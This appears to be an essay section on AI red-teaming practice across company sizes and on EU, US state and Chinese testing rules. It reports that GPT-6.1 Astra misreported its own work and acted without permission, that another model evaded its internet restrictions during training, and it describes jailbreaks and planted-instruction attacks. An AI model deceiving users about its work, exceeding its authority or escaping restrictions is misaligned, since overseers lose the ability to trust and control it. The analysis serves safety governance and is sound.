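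An organisation of any size can warn testers about what they may see, let them choose or refuse topics, and give them breaks. Offering a therapist is not enough if staff worry about what their manager will think. Gillespie and colleagues point out that staff may need an on-call therapist even when nobody uses one. Support from people doing similar work can help, but a start-up's only tester has no such colleagues. The founders should at least avoid giving one person all the disturbing material. Automation can reduce how much of it people read, though the few who check the automated grader's results may then see a higher proportion of disturbing material.

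### From shorter tests to a cancelled release

The best-known complaint about deadlines came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's testers had less than a week with a new model. OpenAI responded by pointing to its automated tools. Automation may well let a company do more testing in a week, but it doesn't give a biologist more time to think about an unfamiliar answer from the model. Neither the report nor the reply shows whether the shorter tests missed anything.

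In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release because of its own test results. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, says the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, and less likely to give up. But it was also less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission or use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

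OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*), but it confirmed the same day that it had shelved the model, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on "how it communicates back to the user" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The press reports describe the second problem more harshly, as deception. Both descriptions could fit the same behaviour, such as an assistant claiming to have checked a file that it never opened.

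Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persistent enough to be useful. Training a model to work through obstacles may also teach it to act without permission. This is a plausible explanation for GPT-6.1's results, but OpenAI had not established the cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause while continuing to refine the underlying model.

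A few days before the cancellation, OpenAI paused training after a model got around its internet restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that this earlier incident involved a different model. Detecting a problem quickly is of limited use if nobody can act on the alert quickly. In the earlier incident, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped.

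OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 despite having commercial reasons to release it. It announced the cancellation one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and competing closely with Anthropic, which was days from its stock market debut.

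This is good evidence that internal safety findings can stop a release at a very large company. It is weaker evidence about adversarial testing, because the reports describe tests of how the model behaved but don't say whether anyone was trying to make it fail. They also don't say who made the final decision or what score the model needed. Jain's public explanation of the decision doesn't mean the head of safety could have blocked the launch alone, since OpenAI's leadership can reject staff recommendations on safeguards.

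Stopping may also have hurt OpenAI less than it first appears. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier, so customers had a recent model to use. A model that acts without permission is also a poor product for a business, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The decision would be more impressive if OpenAI had had no other product to sell and customers would never have noticed the flaw.

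The cancellation doesn't disprove the complaint about short tests, because a company can give testers too little time and still act on what they find. The Wall Street Journal called the cancellation a rare case, but nobody outside the companies knows how rare. Companies usually publish detailed test results when they release a model, so the public record contains mostly tests that ended in a release. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed led to a decision against release, but a model that a company quietly abandoned would probably never have appeared in such a review. Outsiders also don't usually hear about it when a manager overrules a tester's serious finding.

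### Whether size helps

The evidence doesn't show that large companies are generally more or less willing than small ones to delay a release. The table separates what people have reported from what seems likely.

| Question | Larger company | Smaller company | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing? | Can pay for a separate team | Often the people who built the product | Inference from budgets |
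| Who has to agree to a repair? | Possibly several teams | Possibly one engineer | Inference |
| Can testers be overruled? | Yes, by senior engineers or managers | Yes, by a founder | Interviews describe pressure from managers; the founder is an inference |
| What creates pressure to launch? | Rivals and investors | Rivals, and a shortage of cash | Press reports for OpenAI; mostly inference for small firms |
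| What happens during a delay? | Older products may keep earning money | The company may have nothing else to sell | Inference, consistent with the case of GPT-6.1 |

Developers also test their own work in organisations that could probably avoid it. Three participants in *Organization Matters* were engineers who also worked as red teamers, one of them in a team of 20 to 30 people. Another participant said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for flaws where the developers expect them. A separate team gives less protection if its members eat lunch with the developers every day and come to share their assumptions. One manager told testers to skip attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed those. The testers could have checked that assumption with little effort.

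A small firm's speed helps only if it can afford to delay a release. Suppose a start-up spends $150,000 a month and has $450,000 in the bank. A six-week delay would use half its money. Its engineer might fix a simple flaw in an afternoon, but if the flaw requires a redesign, the founders may be more tempted to launch than the managers of a company with ten other products. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may hire specialist firms because they can't employ enough testers themselves. A contractor shares fewer assumptions with the builders but may also have less influence over the launch date.

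### Giving someone the authority to delay

A company should decide in advance which findings would stop a release, and name the person who decides whether a repair has worked. In a large company, this person should not report to the manager responsible for the launch. A more senior executive who overrules the decision should have to give signed, written reasons. OpenAI's reviews before training, internal use and release provide several occasions for such a decision, but they work only if the reviewers can withhold approval.

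Testers also need a way to report a severe finding to someone above the product's managers. Otherwise, the manager who wants to launch can reword the finding, lower its severity rating or ask the testers to stop, as happened with the weather software. Outsourced testers are especially exposed to this pressure, because the client pays their employer. Their contract could require them to send severe findings to a named executive at the client as well as to the product team.

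A ten-person firm can't create this much separation, since the founder may set the date, own most of the company and write some of the code. It can instead keep a risky feature, such as mail forwarding, off by default in the release version and allow the founder to switch it on only after the retest passes. The product can then launch on time without that feature, and nobody has to win an argument about delaying the whole release. The founder could still ignore the rule, so it would help to show any severe finding to an investor or an early customer before launch.

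## What laws require of organisations of different sizes

Laws are harder for a founder to ignore than the company's own rules, but few laws require developers to do adversarial testing before they release an AI system. More laws require them to publish a policy, report an incident or allow an audit, and a company can do all three without testing its systems rigorously.

### The EU's duty to test

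The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires testing by providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that harm from them could spread across the EU market. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Providers must test for systemic risks, so they could comply without testing for minor problems such as offensive jokes. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

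Which models this covers depends mainly on the computing used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single calculations). The European Commission's *Article 51* sets the line at 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a model is capable enough to count. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold.

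According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model is above the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence exempts a provider from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

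The Commission's guidelines are more lenient towards companies that fine-tune someone else's model. These companies become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a team could use almost 2 × 10^25 to change it without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that much computing would be well over the threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

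### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify how long to test or who should do it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies those details in its safety and security chapter. The code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Commission by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and much smaller companies such as Pleias. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

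Signatories to the code agree to test whether jailbreaks can bypass their safeguards and whether fine-tuning can remove them. Their testers should be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the signatory's own risk scenarios. The code also requires some open-ended testing, so a company can't rely entirely on a list of known attacks.

The code suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The 20 days are an example, and several other organisations also tested the model, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitment. But OpenAI would have to explain why three days was enough for the questions Apollo was trying to answer.

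Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards. One of the code's two exceptions is for a company that searches early but finds nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify to the EU's AI Office why it used no outside evaluators. The AI Office should look closely at what the company offered, since a call with a small fee and a short deadline might attract no one.

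The other exception is for a model that is similar to one already assessed, or safer. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and know of no other change that would materially increase the risk. The older model must have been through the full assessment or have reached the market before the code appeared in July 2025. A company releasing a slightly cheaper version of last year's model can therefore avoid another month of outside testing. However, similar models can have very different weaknesses, as the two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 did, so a company using this exception should at least rerun its saved attacks.

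Smaller companies must still test any model that has systemic risk, but they can put less detail in their reports, make one board member responsible for overseeing risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. It can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

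The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests covered model safety, security and independent external evaluations. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A company that kept poor records of its testing may struggle to answer these questions, even if the testing was good.

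### American states: publish, report and submit to audit

According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains, or starts training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

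Under California's law, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. It must also publish the results of its risk assessments and disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law therefore doesn't require it to use them. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. These disclosures are all public, whereas under EU rules most of the detail goes to regulators.

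SB 53 creates an indirect duty to test. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If the framework promises a month of attacks by outside specialists, the company has to deliver them. But the penalty also gives cautious developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators then dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

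New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and also requires a published framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 includes annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California dropped.

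An auditor can find that a developer skipped tests it had promised, or changed a severity rating without recording why. But an auditor who only compares the developer's records with its framework may never try to break the model. A developer that promised five hours of testing could pass such an audit by completing and documenting five hours. The Illinois audits will therefore be most useful where a developer has made specific promises, or where the auditor can also judge whether the promises were adequate.

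The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also provides for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. NIST's generative AI profile is also only advisory.

### China's assessment before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rule has no computing or revenue threshold, so a small company with a public chatbot may have to comply. A product that only calls a model already on file usually goes through a lighter local registration.

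TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set numerical requirements for the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them about forbidden political or social content. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

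Unlike the California law, this makes companies test before the public gets access, and the limit on needless refusals stops them from passing with a model that refuses everything. But the test questions are fixed, and the targets encourage companies to concentrate on forbidden words and topics, as the testers with keyword lists did. Plain questions would miss the kind of escalating conversation that often got past Kimi K2's safeguards. A company could also meet the content targets with an agent that obeys planted instructions and sends a customer's files to a stranger, because the agent can do this without writing anything forbidden.

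### Three organisations under the thresholds

| Rule | What brings an organisation under it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk models | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Test adversarially and report serious incidents |
| EU, other general-purpose models | Roughly 10^23 operations and general abilities | Keep documents and publish a summary of training content |
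| EU, high-risk systems | The use, such as recruitment or some medical devices | Make the system resistant to errors and attacks |
| California, frontier developers | Over 10^26 operations | Publish basic facts about each model |
| California and New York, large developers | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and report incidents |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment before release |

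A frontier developer with $20 billion in revenue that trained a model using 5 × 10^26 operations would exceed every numerical threshold in the table. It would have to test for systemic risks in the EU, and publish and follow its framework in California and New York. It should also expect an annual audit in Illinois from 2028.

A forty-person company trains the 30-billion-parameter model described earlier and publishes the weights. Training takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, so the company falls under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but it has no duty to test adversarially unless the Commission designates the model. If the model's licence meets the conditions for the open-source exemptions, the company mainly needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The California and New York laws don't apply to it. If it also runs a public chatbot in China, it may have to undergo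 the assessment required there.

A twelve-person start-up rents a model and builds an assistant that recommends treatments to doctors. It doesn't train a model, so the computing thresholds don't apply to it. Its obligations under EU law depend on how the assistant is used. If EU law treats the assistant as a medical device that needs outside approval, it will also be a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires such systems to have measures against attacks, including data poisoning and breaches of confidentiality. It doesn't require a red-team exercise, but without attacking its own defences, the start-up would struggle to show that they work.

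The EU has postponed these duties for products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Existing medical device law applies in the meantime. If the start-up's assistant only books appointments, it probably won't count as high-risk, but it could still leak patients' names.

### Should size decide?

One argument for size thresholds is that the same testing takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget. Suppose the law required three specialists to spend 20 days each on each of the four systemic risks listed in the EU's code: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. That would be 240 days of work, costing $360,000 at $1,500 a day. This is 4.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $8 million a year, but less than 0.002% for one that spends $20 billion.

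The small developer would also have to write reports, negotiate contracts and answer regulators' questions. A frontier developer has a compliance department to do this work, but at a company of forty people, the engineer who writes the report might otherwise have run the tests, so a badly designed duty could reduce testing.

Supporters of thresholds add that the most severe risks are concentrated in a few models, so a regulator with limited staff can do more good by examining five of them closely than by collecting 500 thin reports. The amount of computing used in training is also a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training ends and before anyone has measured what the model can do.

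Critics reply that a small developer can make a dangerous model. Revenue is an especially poor measure of that danger. Even if one of Z.ai's models used more than 10^26 operations, the company's 2025 revenue of $105 million would be far below California's threshold for large developers, though just above the draft's original $100 million threshold.

Training compute is a better measure of capability than revenue, but it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25, the EU's threshold, in two years. Soon afterwards, developers could train an equally dangerous model below the threshold. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and California must review its definitions every year from 2027. Either review could come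 too late for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall it after release.

Smaller developers usually trail the leaders, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, so regulators and security teams have some time to prepare. Defenders of thresholds can fairly use this to argue for lighter rules when a model is well behind what is already public. The argument is much less convincing for a team close to the frontier, whose testing should depend on what its model can do rather than on its headcount.

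The other objection is that a less powerful model can still do serious harm, depending on how it is used. A model far below every computing threshold could recommend ten times the safe dose of a drug because someone planted an instruction in a patient's notes. Laws for frontier developers aren't meant to prevent this, and the EU deals with it through separate rules on use. Such rules can apply to companies of every size, as the EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images has done since 2 December 2026. But the rules that cover the medical start-up don't apply until August 2028, and it could treat thousands of patients before then.

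The best arrangement would base testing requirements on a system's capability and use, and base paperwork and help on the organisation's size. The EU's code already does some of this by reducing reports for smaller companies without excusing them from testing. The law could require a small open-weight developer to start by comparing its model with public ones, as suggested earlier for the forty-person team, and to bring in outside specialists only if the new model is clearly more dangerous. The medical start-up would skip tests for weapons advice and test for planted instructions, wrong doses and access to other patients' records.
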